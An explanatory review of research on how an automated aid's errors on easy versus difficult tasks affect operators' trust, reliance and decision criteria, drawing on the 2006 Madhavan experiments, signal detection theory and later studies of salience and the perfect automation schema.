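# Automation errors on easy and difficult tasks: effects on operators' trust and performance

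## Easy errors, difficult errors, and how their effects are measured

An automated aid detects, diagnoses or recommends, and a person, the operator, can accept or reject its output. Pilots, airport security staff and doctors reading scans use such aids. No aid is right every time. Researchers study how an aid's errors affect the operator's trust in it and the quality of the decisions the operator makes with its help.

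An analyst might use an automated aid that marks vehicles in aerial photographs. The aid misses a truck parked on open ground in full sun, which the analyst sees at once. Later, it marks a vehicle in a blurred photograph of a wood, where she can see nothing. Remembering the truck, she reports the image as empty, although the vehicle is there. The aid's error on an easy photograph has led her to reject its correct answer on a difficult one, where she needed help. Experiments published in 2006 found people behaving much like this, but some later experiments, including recent work with AI systems, did not.

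### Easy for whom?

An easy error is an error by the aid on a task the operator could readily do correctly alone. A difficult error is an error on a task the operator often gets wrong alone. Both definitions depend only on the operator's unaided performance. If the aid misses a truck that an image analyst could readily see, the error is easy, even if an odd paint colour or unusual camera angle made the truck hard for the software to detect. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, note that researchers have mostly estimated difficulty for people and difficulty for AI separately, and have done little to compare them.

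The cleanest way to apply the definition is to have people try the tasks without the aid. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022) did this for a study of text classifiers in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*. They gave 54 crowd workers single sentences from descriptions of a jacket or a laptop that somebody wanted to buy, and asked which product each sentence was about. A sentence counted as easy if every worker got it right, such as one that mentioned pockets and a hood. It counted as difficult if 70 to 80% were right, and as impossible if 40 to 60% were right, which is about the rate expected from guessing. A wish for a cheap new one, for example, fits either product. The correct answers did not depend on the workers' votes, since each description came from someone who had been told to describe one of the two products. The grading is still rough, because each sentence got at least ten votes but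 not hundreds, and a group average can be wrong about any particular operator.

Other studies fit the definition less closely. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) used an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions, and graded the tasks by the complexity of the diagram, from three connected boxes to seven. People can draw the small diagrams faster, but a patient person would probably get the large ones right too, so the "hard" tasks are laborious more than error-prone.

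Errors differ in more than easiness, and experiments need to separate its effect from those of the other differences, such as frequency. An aid that fails on easy tasks as well as difficult ones has usually failed more often, and operators might object only to the number of errors. Anthis and colleagues therefore varied easiness and frequency independently. Each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and saw one, three or five errors, all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Error counts can also omit differences in how errors occur. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) gives the example of software that misses a person in one or two images of a sequence, which people may well judge less harshly than never detecting the person at all.

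The severity of an error is also separate from its difficulty. A missed tumour does more harm than an unnecessary second scan, whether the tumour was easy or hard to see. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) varied importance by telling one group of participants that images containing a target mattered most, and another group that images without a target did.

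Researchers also have to account for when an error occurs. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long groups worked with a fault-finding aid before it failed, and for some participants this was the second failure. Failures changed trust more than correct recommendations did. If every participant does the easy tasks first, easy errors are also early errors, and researchers cannot separate the effects of easiness and timing. Anthis and colleagues gave some participants the tasks roughly from easiest to hardest and gave others the reverse order.

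### Trust and reliance

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Experimenters usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is the behavior of acting on the aid's output, either by accepting a mark on a photograph or by taking the absence of a mark as an all-clear. Some studies call it "dependence" or "compliance".

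People tend to rely on automation they trust, but Lee and See stress that trust does not fully determine reliance. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or find the effort greater than the benefit. Conversely, Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have a low opinion of a system and still have to use it. Reliance also depends on workload and on operators' confidence in their own ability. That confidence complicates any study of easy and difficult tasks. An analyst whose trust in the aid stays the same all day will rely on it more when the photographs are blurred, because she trusts herself less.

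Trust also varies in what Lee and See call functional specificity, the degree to which it follows the capabilities of particular functions of a system rather than the system as a whole. The analyst's trust in the example had low functional specificity because she formed one opinion of the aid on open ground and applied it in the woods. Whether that was unreasonable depends on how much a failure in the open reveals about performance on blurred images, and she had very little evidence to judge by.

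Operators' trust ratings don't always match their behaviour, so a study that reports only ratings doesn't show what operators would have done. One of several behavioural measures is whether users switch to the AI's answer when their own first answer differs from it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) had users report their trust after each problem, then used this measure on the next problem. Counting only disagreements matters because a person who agrees with an aid may have reached the same answer unaided. Raees and Papangelis object to using plain agreement as a measure of reliance for the same reason.

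Anthis and colleagues used bids to measure how likely participants thought the tool was to succeed. After the demonstration, participants could bid for the chance to have the tool attempt a new diagram, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. The computer then drew a random price, and a participant whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, nobody gains by bidding more or less than the chance is worth to them. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should bid $0.50 times their estimate of the probability of success, so a bid of $0.25 implies a belief that the tool will succeed half the time. People who dislike risk will bid less for the same belief. Participants also rated what they expected from AI, before and after, which gives a measure of attitude to compare with the bids.

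Low reliance on an automated aid is a fault only when using the aid would improve results. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) is the source of the standard terms. Disuse is rejecting an aid that would help, and misuse is over-relying on an aid by following it when the operator should have checked or overruled it. Lee and See give a real example of each. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

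Whether an operator should rely on an aid depends on the task as much as on the aid. Suppose an analyst working alone correctly judges 99% of clear photographs and 60% of blurred ones, while the aid correctly judges 85% of both. She should overrule the aid when they disagree about a clear photograph. Always overruling it on blurred ones is disuse, because she then gets 60% of them right when she could get 85% by following the aid. Losing trust in the aid only on clear photographs would therefore do no harm.

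### Misses, false alarms and the decision criterion

An aid that looks for targets can miss a target that is present or raise a false alarm when there is none. Matzen and colleagues included both errors in a search task in which participants looked for a T among L-like shapes on a cloudy background. A simulated algorithm drew a box around the letter it had supposedly identified as a T. In a false alarm, the image contained no T and the box surrounded an L. In a miss, the image contained a T but no box. The researchers also included a combined error, in which the image contained a T but the box surrounded the wrong letter.

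Misses took more work to check than false alarms. A participant could catch a false alarm by inspecting the letter in the box, but had to search all ten letters to catch a miss. Without any aid, participants classified 80.2% of the images correctly and found about 74% of the targets, so the search took effort. An experiment that compared easy misses with difficult false alarms would therefore confound the difficulty of the image with the difficulty of checking the error.

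Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and they blame designers who set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose an aid catches 90% of targets and raises a false alarm on 10% of empty images, and one image in a hundred contains a target. In 1,000 images, the aid flags 9 of the 10 targets and 99 of the 990 empty images, so only about one flag in twelve is correct.

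The operator's final decisions can also be misses or false alarms. Researchers usually analyze them with signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people distinguish two kinds of case and how inclined they are to give one answer. The theory assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence in the observer's mind. Cases with a target produce more evidence on average than cases without one, but the two ranges overlap. The observer says "target" whenever the evidence passes a certain level, called the decision criterion.

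Two rates describe the results. The hit rate, H, is the share of target cases in which the person says "target". The false alarm rate, F, is the share of cases without a target in which the person says the same. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d' = z(H) - z(F)

c = -0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z is the inverse of the normal distribution. It turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is -0.84. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average evidence from target cases and the average from the others. At zero the person cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is zero when the person favours neither answer. It is negative when the person says "target" on little evidence and positive when they demand a lot. (Some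 authors drop the minus sign in front of the formula, which reverses the reading.)

An invented example shows why both numbers are necessary. An analyst reads 200 photographs, half of which contain a vehicle. She reports 80 of the 100 vehicles and raises 20 false alarms, so H is 0.80 and F is 0.20. Her d' is 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68, her c is 0, and she is right 80% of the time. The next week she reads another 200 and reports 90 of the 100 vehicles but raises 35 false alarms, so H is 0.90 and F is 0.35. Her d' is almost unchanged at 1.67, which means she distinguishes photographs with vehicles from those without about as well as before. But her c has fallen to about -0.45 because she now reports vehicles too readily, and her accuracy has dropped to 77.5%.

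Accuracy alone could not have shown that, and it also depends on how common targets are. The same readiness to say "target" would give her an accuracy of 67.5% if one photograph in ten contained a vehicle and 87.5% if nine in ten did, while the neutral criterion gives 80% whatever the proportion. Whether a shift in c helps or harms depends on the mix of cases and how serious each kind of mistake is.

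Loss of trust in an aid can move the criterion in either direction. An analyst who stops believing the aid's marks will report fewer vehicles, and c rises. If she stops believing its all-clears, she will report more, and c falls. A drop in d' would suggest a loss of sensitivity, as might happen when an operator ignores good information. The remedy depends on which measure has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Usually this is because their criterion has moved, and the remedies for that would fail if their sensitivity had declined.

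The formulas do not work for perfect scores, which is a problem for easy tasks in particular. An operator who finds every plainly visible target has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The most common correction replaces the 1 with (n - 0.5)/n, where n is the number of target cases. A perfect record then gives a z of 1.96 with 20 targets and 2.58 with 100, so part of any d' on easy cases may reflect the length of the experiment. The measure also assumes that evidence varies equally with and without a target, which cannot be tested with yes-or-no answers.

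With these measures, researchers can hold an aid's error rate fixed and change only which items it gets wrong. Papenmeier and colleagues invented three classifiers that each mislabelled 8 of the same 30 sentences, for an accuracy of 73%. One made all its mistakes on easy sentences, another on difficult sentences, and the third on impossible ones. If the number of errors is the same, does it matter where they fall, and why?

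## The 2006 experiments on easy errors

By 2006, researchers already knew that people misjudge how reliable an imperfect aid is and often rate it too low. One common explanation, given in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), is that people expect automation to be flawless, so they give each error too much weight. Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, describes a fuller version by Dzindolet and colleagues. In this account, operators compare how reliable the aid seems with how reliable they think they are without it, and depend on whichever seems more reliable. They seldom know the true reliability of either. Because they expect perfection, they also readily remember the aid's errors and may abandon an aid that performs better than they do.

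This explains why errors in general reduce trust, but not why one error should reduce it more than another. Most experiments had varied only how often an aid failed, but Lee and Moray (1992), in a study that Spain summarises, varied how badly it failed. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for sixty trials, during which a pump sometimes malfunctioned. Trust fell in proportion to the size of the fault, and after severe faults it took time to recover. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson investigated a factor separate from the frequency and size of failures, which was whether the operator could have done the job herself, in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Humans Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (2006).

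### Two detection experiments

Both experiments used a target detection task with easy and difficult trials, in which an automated aid advised the participant. In the first experiment, the aid's errors were misses, which occurred only on easy trials for one group and only on difficult trials for another.

The second experiment also varied the type of error, so some participants had an aid that missed targets and others had one that raised false alarms. The comparison changed too. Some aids failed only on difficult trials and others failed on both difficult and easy trials, but none failed only on easy trials.

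In both experiments, participants whose aid made easy errors trusted it less, and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, than participants whose aid made only difficult errors. Their decision criterion also shifted downwards, and they performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

The extra disagreement occurred on the difficult trials, where participants needed help. This is a difference between groups, so it doesn't imply that anyone relied on the aid less on difficult trials than on easy ones. Spain cites work by Wickens and colleagues in which operators depended more on automated cues when the task was difficult, and the 2006 participants may well have done the same. In that case, those who had seen easy errors would have increased their reliance by less.

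### Which group had the better aid?

In the first experiment, participants disagreed more with the aid that made easy errors, even though it missed no targets on the difficult trials and so had the better record on them.

A hypothetical example shows how much better off they could have been. Suppose there are 100 easy trials and 100 difficult ones, half of each with a target, and two aids each miss 20 targets and raise no false alarms. Both aids are right 90% of the time, but the one that misses only easy targets is right on all 100 difficult trials, while the one that misses only difficult targets is right on 80 of them. A participant who needs no help with the easy trials and follows the aid on the difficult ones would get all 200 trials right with the first aid and 180 with the second. The aid that errs only on easy trials is therefore more useful, provided that its user knows where it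 fails.

Participants had to work that out from the errors they saw. Madhavan and colleagues suggest giving operators specific information about an aid's functional limitations so that they can better compare its accuracy with their own. In the invented case, operators could simply be told to ignore the aid when the target would be plain to see and follow it otherwise.

The comparison isolates the effect of the errors being easy only if both aids missed the same number of targets. But even if the aid with easy errors missed more, participants were wrong to disagree with it more on the difficult trials, because it missed no targets there.

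The second experiment is harder to interpret because there are two ways to build an aid that fails on both easy and difficult trials. An experimenter can add errors on easy trials to the aid that fails on difficult ones, but then it fails more often overall, and participants may be reacting to the number of errors. Or she can keep the total fixed and move some errors from difficult trials to easy ones, which improves the aid's performance on difficult trials. Either way, the aid does at least as well on difficult trials as the one it is compared with, so its performance there cannot explain the extra distrust. Only the design with a fixed total would show that the easiness of the trials mattered, rather than the number of errors.

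Anthis and colleagues later compared the two influences directly. Before collecting data on their diagram-drawing tool, they predicted that moving its errors from hard tasks to easy ones would reduce use at least as much as adding two errors would. This prediction specifies a minimum size for the effect of easiness, which a comparison of two groups with different error counts cannot do.

The aid in the second experiment was more realistic, because software that fails on easy cases usually fails on hard ones too. Finding the same pattern with this aid makes it less likely that the first result depended on using an artificial aid that missed trucks in full sun but never in the woods.

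### From distrust to worse decisions

Madhavan and colleagues attribute the poorer performance to the shift in criterion. By the usual convention, a downward shift means that participants were more willing to report targets. This makes sense, since they had seen the aid miss obvious targets and could no longer take its silence to mean that no target was present. On difficult trials, their own evidence was also poor.

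A shift in criterion is probably only part of the damage, though. A participant in the first experiment whose aid never errs on difficult trials might follow it almost always, with a hit rate of 0.99 and a false alarm rate of 0.01. Her criterion, c, would be 0 and her sensitivity, d', would be 4.65. If she then loses faith in the aid's all-clears and overrules one in five of them, her hit rate stays the same but her false alarm rate rises to 0.20. Her criterion falls to -0.74, as in the 2006 results, but her sensitivity also falls, to 3.17. The all-clears she overruled were the best information she had. Urging her to be more cautious about reporting targets would not restore that information, and it might make her miss real targets.

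In the second experiment, the aid's false alarms on plainly empty images gave participants reason to doubt its marks, which should have raised their criterion. A downward shift would be puzzling, because it would mean that participants doubted the all-clears of an aid whose only visible fault was false alarms. People might do that if they form a single low opinion of the aid and apply it to everything the aid does, which would be an example of what Lee and See call low functional specificity. This explanation is tentative, because misses and false alarms could have affected trust and disagreement similarly but the criterion somewhat differently.

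Other researchers have found that the type of error matters. Spain reports considerable evidence that false alarms do more damage than misses, and that false alarms make operators less ready to act on an alarm, while misses make them less ready to treat silence as an all-clear. Dixon and Wickens (2003) gave participants a simulated unmanned aircraft to fly, with gauges to watch, ground targets to find and an alarm for system failures that was right 67% of the time. When all the alarm's errors were false alarms, participants detected fewer system failures than those whose alarm only missed or those who had no alarm. When all its errors were misses, they found fewer ground targets, presumably because they were busy checking the gauges. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) concludes instead that misses do more harm. An alerting system with four false alarms for every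 miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task.

The type of error may have made more difference in these experiments because people had several things to do at once. Checking for misses requires constant attention, which leaves less for the other tasks. In a simple detection task, the participant inspects every image anyway. The similar effects of misses and false alarms in 2006 are therefore weak evidence that the two would affect a pilot or a driver similarly.

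### Did participants know when the aid was wrong?

The meaning of a result like this one depends on whether the experimenter tells participants the right answer after each trial. Without feedback, participants notice when the aid misses an easy target because they can see the target themselves, but they overlook many of its misses on difficult trials. The aid then looks nearly perfect to the group with difficult errors, so the experiment in effect compares people who noticed the aid's errors with people who noticed few of them.

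With feedback, participants learn of every error. If their trust still fell further after easy errors, they must have judged those errors more harshly, not merely noticed more of them. The effects Madhavan and colleagues report would fit either explanation.

Later writers have mostly favored the first interpretation. Spain attributes the finding to how conspicuous errors are, as does *Learning From the Slips of Others* (2018), a study of brain responses to automated agents' errors.

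Feedback also affects how closely an experiment resembles a job. Airport screeners normally never find out whether a bag they cleared was safe. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) therefore gave professional screeners feedback on 66 practice trials and none on the 534 that followed. They also told the screeners beforehand how often the system detected bombs and how often it raised false alarms. This let the screeners get to know the system before working much as they would at a checkpoint.

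### Simulated tasks and working operators

In a simulation, the experimenter knows which images contain targets, decides where the aid will fail and assigns people to aids at random. Nobody could do this at a real checkpoint, because it would mean letting a detector miss obvious bombs. The 2006 experiments are therefore good evidence that easy errors can cause people to reject sound advice, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens at work or how much harm it does.

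One difference is that working operators rarely see a target. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, note that prohibited articles are extremely rare in real cabin baggage. Even when airports project recorded images of weapons onto passengers' bags to keep screeners alert, only about 2 to 4% of bags seem to contain one. At such low rates, most of the alarms from a good detector are false.

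In their own experiment, they tested 100 professional airport screeners on images of electronic devices, some of which had bombs, guns or knives built into them. One group saw the devices in separate trays, which made the task easier, and another saw them inside packed bags. Both groups had help from a simulated explosives detector that marked 75% of the bombs and raised false alarms on 9% of the other images. The detector was right on 90% of the images, but only about one alarm in four was correct because only about 4% of the images contained a bomb. The detector helped screeners find bombs in the devices in trays, but when the devices were inside bags, screeners ignored many of the alarms and missed many bombs.

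So trained people do reject correct advice on difficult images. But each group saw devices in only one of the two placements, so the screeners with packed bags could not have been reacting to failures on devices in trays. Huegli and colleagues had expected them to ignore alarms because they got many false ones and could not tell which were true. Anyone applying the 2006 findings to a workplace therefore needs more evidence than operators overruling an aid on difficult cases. Showing that the aid's easy errors were responsible would take a comparison with similar operators whose aid had made none, and few workplaces can provide one.

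Another worry is that untrained participants may make mistakes that professionals have learned to avoid. Research on a related problem provides some evidence. Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005), two of whom also worked on the 2006 experiments, had students look for knives in grey X-ray images. When the aid marked the wrong part of an image that contained a knife, the students missed most of the knives. The 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues tested professional screeners on a similar task, using realistic colour images and a detector that looked only for explosives. Its marks could therefore draw attention away from a gun or a knife elsewhere in the bag. The professionals also missed more knives when the detector marked the wrong place, so training had not removed the problem, at least for targets that are harder to spot. This effect concerns where people look rather than whether they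 trust the aid, so it only indirectly supports the idea that professionals would react to easy errors as the 2006 participants did.

Time is another difference, because opinions of an aid can change a lot even within one session. Spain describes an experiment by Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) in which participants screened 200 pieces of simulated luggage with an adviser introduced as either an expert or a novice. When an automated adviser was right 70% of the time, participants at first followed the supposed expert more than the supposed novice, but by the end they followed it less. An operator who uses the same aid for months has far longer to revise a first impression. The distrust that easy errors cause might fade as the aid's successes accumulate, or it might persist if the operator overrules the aid on difficult cases and never learns that it was right.

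### Replications and near relatives

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either experiment, using the same task and placement of errors. The closest studies each test part of the finding.

Spain pairs the 2006 study with an experiment by Maltz and Shinar (2003), who also gave participants an imperfect aid for detecting targets and varied the quality of the images. The aid's cues improved performance on difficult images and worsened it on easy ones. Maltz and Shinar thought that the cues had added to the workload. Spain proposes instead that participants could see the aid's errors on the clear images, lost trust in it and stopped using it. Maltz and Shinar did not measure trust, so their results don't show which explanation is right. The two findings are also less alike than Spain suggests, because Maltz and Shinar's participants did worse on easy images, whereas Madhavan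 and colleagues found that distrust spread to difficult trials.

Spain's own experiment had 115 participants search simulated radar images for hidden military targets. It varied the quality of the images, the confidence the aid expressed and whether participants thought the aid was an expert or a novice. According to Huegli and colleagues, participants reported noticing the aid's errors better when the images were clear, which supports part of the usual explanation of the 2006 results. However, Spain did not compare aids that failed on different kinds of images, so the experiment does not show whether errors on clear images reduce reliance on the aid when images are poor. The experiment was also not wholly independent of the 2006 work, since Madhavan sat on Spain's dissertation committee.

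Anthis and colleagues varied whether the tool's errors fell on easy or difficult tasks. They expected easy errors to reduce use more because they are more surprising and leave people less certain what the tool can do. Participants bid for the tool's help but made no detection decisions, so the experiment can test whether easy errors make people less willing to use a tool, but not whether they shift the decision criterion or lead to worse decisions.

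## The view that easy errors hurt because they are noticed

Most later writers explain the 2006 results by salience, arguing that operators notice an aid's easy errors but miss many of its difficult ones. They add that when the aid misses a truck in full sun, the failure looks worse because the analyst has just found the truck herself. It also surprises her if she thought the software was almost infallible, and she is likely to remember it.

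Several experiments support the idea that people judge an aid by the errors they can see. There is much less evidence that a failure does more damage because the operator succeeded where the aid failed, or because she expected the aid to be perfect.

### A biased sample of errors

Suppose two aids each check 100 photographs, 50 clear and 50 blurred, and each makes ten errors. Aid A errs only on clear photographs and aid B only on blurred ones. An analyst who isn't told the right answers notices nine of A's errors but only three of B's. She would estimate A's accuracy at 91% and B's at 97%, although both are right 90% of the time.

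Most real aids make both kinds of error. If a single aid made all twenty of these errors, only half would be on clear photographs, but those would make up nine of the twelve she knew about, so she would know mainly about the failures that look worst.

She can also make the opposite mistake and take correct advice for an error, because she is wrong herself. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give a formula for how often two people will agree on a question with two possible answers. If one is right with probability a and the other with probability b, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

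ab + (1 - a)(1 - b)

If an analyst is right about 99% of clear photographs and 60% of blurred ones, and her aid is right about 85% of both, they would agree on 84% of the clear photographs and 57% of the blurred ones. If she counted every disagreement as an error by the aid, the blurred photographs would lower her trust in it more. The salience account therefore holds only if operators give little weight to disagreements when they are unsure of their own answers.

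It would be sensible for operators to lose more trust in an adviser who disagrees with them when they are surer of their own answer. Someone who is 80% sure of her answer should give an adviser who disagrees a 20% chance of being right. If she is only 55% sure, the chance is 45%, and she learns almost nothing about the adviser from the disagreement.

Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people behave this way. Their participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, judged which box held more, and said how confident they were. They then heard an adviser's opinion and could revise their answer. Each adviser was a photograph with a recorded voice, and the researchers controlled the advice.

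In the third experiment, all the advisers were right about 70% of the time and agreed with participants equally often overall. When participants were right and confident, a like-minded adviser disagreed with them 20% of the time and a contrary adviser 40%. When participants were right but unsure, these rates were reversed. Disagreeing with a correct answer is an error when there are only two options, so the contrary adviser in effect made more easy errors and the like-minded adviser made more difficult ones.

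Participants who received no feedback trusted the like-minded adviser most. Its lead over the contrary adviser was small enough to be due to chance, but they clearly trusted it more than a third adviser, whose errors did not depend on participants' confidence. Another group learned after every trial whether their final answer was wrong, so they could work out when an adviser had erred. This group clearly trusted the contrary adviser more than the like-minded one. People who could detect every error did not trust an adviser less for making easy ones. They may have valued an adviser who backed them up when they were right but unsure. This is fairly good evidence for the salience account, although it comes from only 48 people and from advisers with human faces.

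An earlier experiment in the same series showed how people miss an adviser's mistakes when they make the same mistakes themselves. Some advisers were right 80% of the time and others 60%, and separately, some agreed with participants 80% of the time and others 60%. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings followed agreement, not accuracy, although the more accurate advisers did shift participants' answers more.

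Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people had no information about a model's performance, how much they relied on it depended on how much it agreed with them in cases where they were confident. The effect of this agreement changed once they learned the model's overall performance.

Another way to test the idea is to keep the errors the same and vary who sees them. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods labelled by a simulated classifier, which got 21 wrong. Some participants had studied entomology at university, and the rest knew little or nothing about it. The novices overestimated the classifier's accuracy and trusted it about equally whether the errors came first or last. The entomologists' trust fell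 when errors began to appear, and if the errors came first, it started low and stayed low. One entomologist noticed that the labels had improved towards the end, but said that by then "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous".

The two groups differed in more than their knowledge of insects, since most of the novices were computing students, who might think better of software anyway. But a liking for software would not easily explain why the order of the errors mattered only to people who could recognise them.

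In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had participants supervise a simulated spacecraft's life support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid fail at the start of a two-hour session. For the rest of the session, they checked 97% of the data needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92% among those who had seen no failure. Their trust slowly recovered but did not reach the other group's level. So a failure can affect an operator long after it happens. However, the experiment did not compare easy errors with difficult ones, so it does not show that people remember easy errors for longer.

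### Easy errors that people miss

Operators do not notice every error on tasks they can do. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) had 175 adults compare crowd sizes and identify similar-looking animals with help from a machine learning system. People trusted its wrong recommendations even on tasks they mostly got right. A recommendation can evidently change what someone sees or concludes.

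Reichenbach and colleagues found that even careful checking can fail to catch an aid's error. Their participants had spent about four hours learning to find faults without help and had passed a test of this skill. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 11 of the 88 participants followed it. Five of those 11 had opened all the data that contradicted the diagnosis, but four of the five seemed not to have taken it in.

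How much this matters depends on how many easy errors operators miss. If the analyst in the example noticed only five of aid A's ten errors, she would put its accuracy at 95%, close to the 97% she gives aid B, and most of the difference in her trust would disappear. An experimenter testing the salience account therefore needs to measure how many errors participants notice, rather than assume they notice all the easy ones.

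### Comparison with the operator's own success

A noticed error might also do more damage because the operator got the same task right. Psychologists call it a contrast effect when a person judges one thing differently because of something else they have just seen or are seeing at the same time. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) suggests this happens with automated cars, because people judge a car's errors against their own driving ability.

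In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) tested directly for a contrast effect. They showed 75 people 150 pictures for two seconds each and then distracted them with a writing task. In each of the 40 trials that followed, participants saw two pictures and picked the one they had seen before. They then saw an aid's recommendation, chose again, learned whether their final answer was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

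When both the aid and the final answer were wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant's first choice had been right and by 4.2 points if it had been wrong. The difference is in the expected direction but is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Noticing more errors cannot explain it, because the feedback let participants work out every failure.

Contrast is not the only possible reason for the 5.0-point drop in trust. Those participants started with the right answer and then changed it on the aid's bad advice, which is annoying in itself. Participants who were right at first and rejected the bad advice are closer to the case of an easy error, because an analyst who can see a truck in full sun does not change her mind when the aid fails to mark it. Their trust fell by only 3.7 points, slightly less than when participants had been wrong all along. A contrast effect alone should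 have made their loss greater.

Yang and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. People partly forgave an error that did no harm. Most easy errors do no harm because operators catch them, so outcome bias should make these errors easier to forgive. This may offset some or all of any contrast effect.

The experiment also measured easiness loosely, by whether participants were right at first. A participant who guesses between two pictures will be right half the time, so some of the trials counted as easy were hard for the people who got them right.

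The results for the aid's successes were clearer. Trust rose by 1.9 points when the aid corrected a participant's mistake, but by only 1.2 when it confirmed an answer that was already right. An aid that errs only on easy tasks should benefit from this difference, because it is right on every difficult task, where operators most often need correcting. But it will benefit only if operators find out that it was right. Without feedback, they see its failures on easy tasks and may never learn of its successes on difficult ones, so the sample of its record they see is even less representative than the example of the two aids suggested.

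### The perfect automation schema

The salience account also includes surprise. Researchers call the expectation that automation will be flawless the "perfect automation schema". Someone who expects this of machines but not of people should at first trust a machine more than a human adviser, then lose more trust when it errs, and end up trusting it less than a human who made the same error.

Research on algorithm aversion is consistent with this view. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), as summarised by Nourani and colleagues, found that people who had seen an algorithm make an error tended to avoid it and prefer a human.

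According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, the schema combines a high expectation of how well automation will perform with an all-or-none belief that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all. The two are only weakly related, and in the research the paper describes, only the all-or-none belief predicted how much trust people lost after errors.

More recent experiments have cast doubt on whether people hold the schema at all. In *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022) reported three experiments, on loan applications, simulated X-rays and containers at a chemical plant. They told each participant that the advice came from an AI system, a conventional decision support system or an experienced colleague. Each participant made ten decisions, and for half of the participants the seventh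 recommendation was obviously wrong. In the X-ray task, for example, the adviser put the share of suspicious tissue at 8% when bright areas covered 59% of the image.

In the X-ray experiment, participants gave the human colleague an average trust rating of 83 out of 100, compared with 70 for the conventional system and 66 for the AI. An obvious error lowered trust, but no more for the machines than for the colleague. Participants in the other two experiments also trusted the human most and did not penalize machines more for errors. Participants did not seem to expect perfection either. They estimated the reliability of the X-ray advice at 77% on average, although the researchers had told them it was over 90% and it had been right at least nine times out of ten.

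Most earlier studies had not presented the human adviser as an expert, which may explain the conflict. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues tested this in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* with another simulated X-ray task, in which the adviser was described as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Each participant received perfect advice, then imperfect, then perfect again. They trusted the expert most, the AI next and the novice least, so whether people trust a machine more than a human seems to depend on how expert they believe the human is. Trust fell after failures and recovered afterwards, and people forgave all three advisers to a similar extent.

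These findings weaken the part of the salience account that relies on surprise, but they do not refute the whole account, because an error can lower trust even if nobody expected perfection. The schema alone could not explain the 2006 results either. Someone who expects perfection should be as surprised by an error on a difficult task as by one on an easy task, if she learns of both. The explanation also requires that operators notice errors on easy tasks more often, or believe that some tasks should be easier for machines than others.

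In the X-ray task of the 2022 experiments, 32 of the 150 participants who received the absurd recommendation followed it exactly, which gives a rough idea of how often people miss an obvious error. Rieger and colleagues excluded these participants from the analysis because they could not tell inattention from excessive trust. The results therefore come mainly from people who had noticed the error.

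### Brain responses to an aid's errors

Asking people how much they trust a machine can change their view of it, so in *Learning From the Slips of Others*, de Visser, Beatty and colleagues looked for a measure of trust that did not depend on asking. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of people watching algorithms work, and compared it with ordinary trust ratings, analysing data from 19 participants. In some blocks, participants did the task themselves, reporting the direction of an arrow flanked by other arrows. In others, they saw a single arrow, and a light showed which direction an algorithm had supposedly chosen. Two of the four algorithms were right 90% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. A story described one algorithm in each pair as the work of top programmers and the other as the work of poor ones.

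The algorithms' errors produced two signals. The first came about a fifth of a second after the algorithm's choice, and researchers associate it with automatic error detection. It did not vary measurably with the algorithm's reliability. The second came about a tenth of a second later, and researchers associate it with conscious awareness of an error. It averaged 6.3 microvolts for errors by the more reliable algorithms and 3.6 for errors by the less reliable ones, and it was larger when participants gave the algorithm a higher trust rating. The stories about the programmers had no measurable effect on either signal.

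De Visser and colleagues connect the awareness signal to salience. Rare errors are unexpected and attract more attention, and the researchers suggest that errors on easy tasks stand out in a similar way. They describe the signal's correlation with trust as direct evidence that awareness of errors is a critical mechanism in trust.

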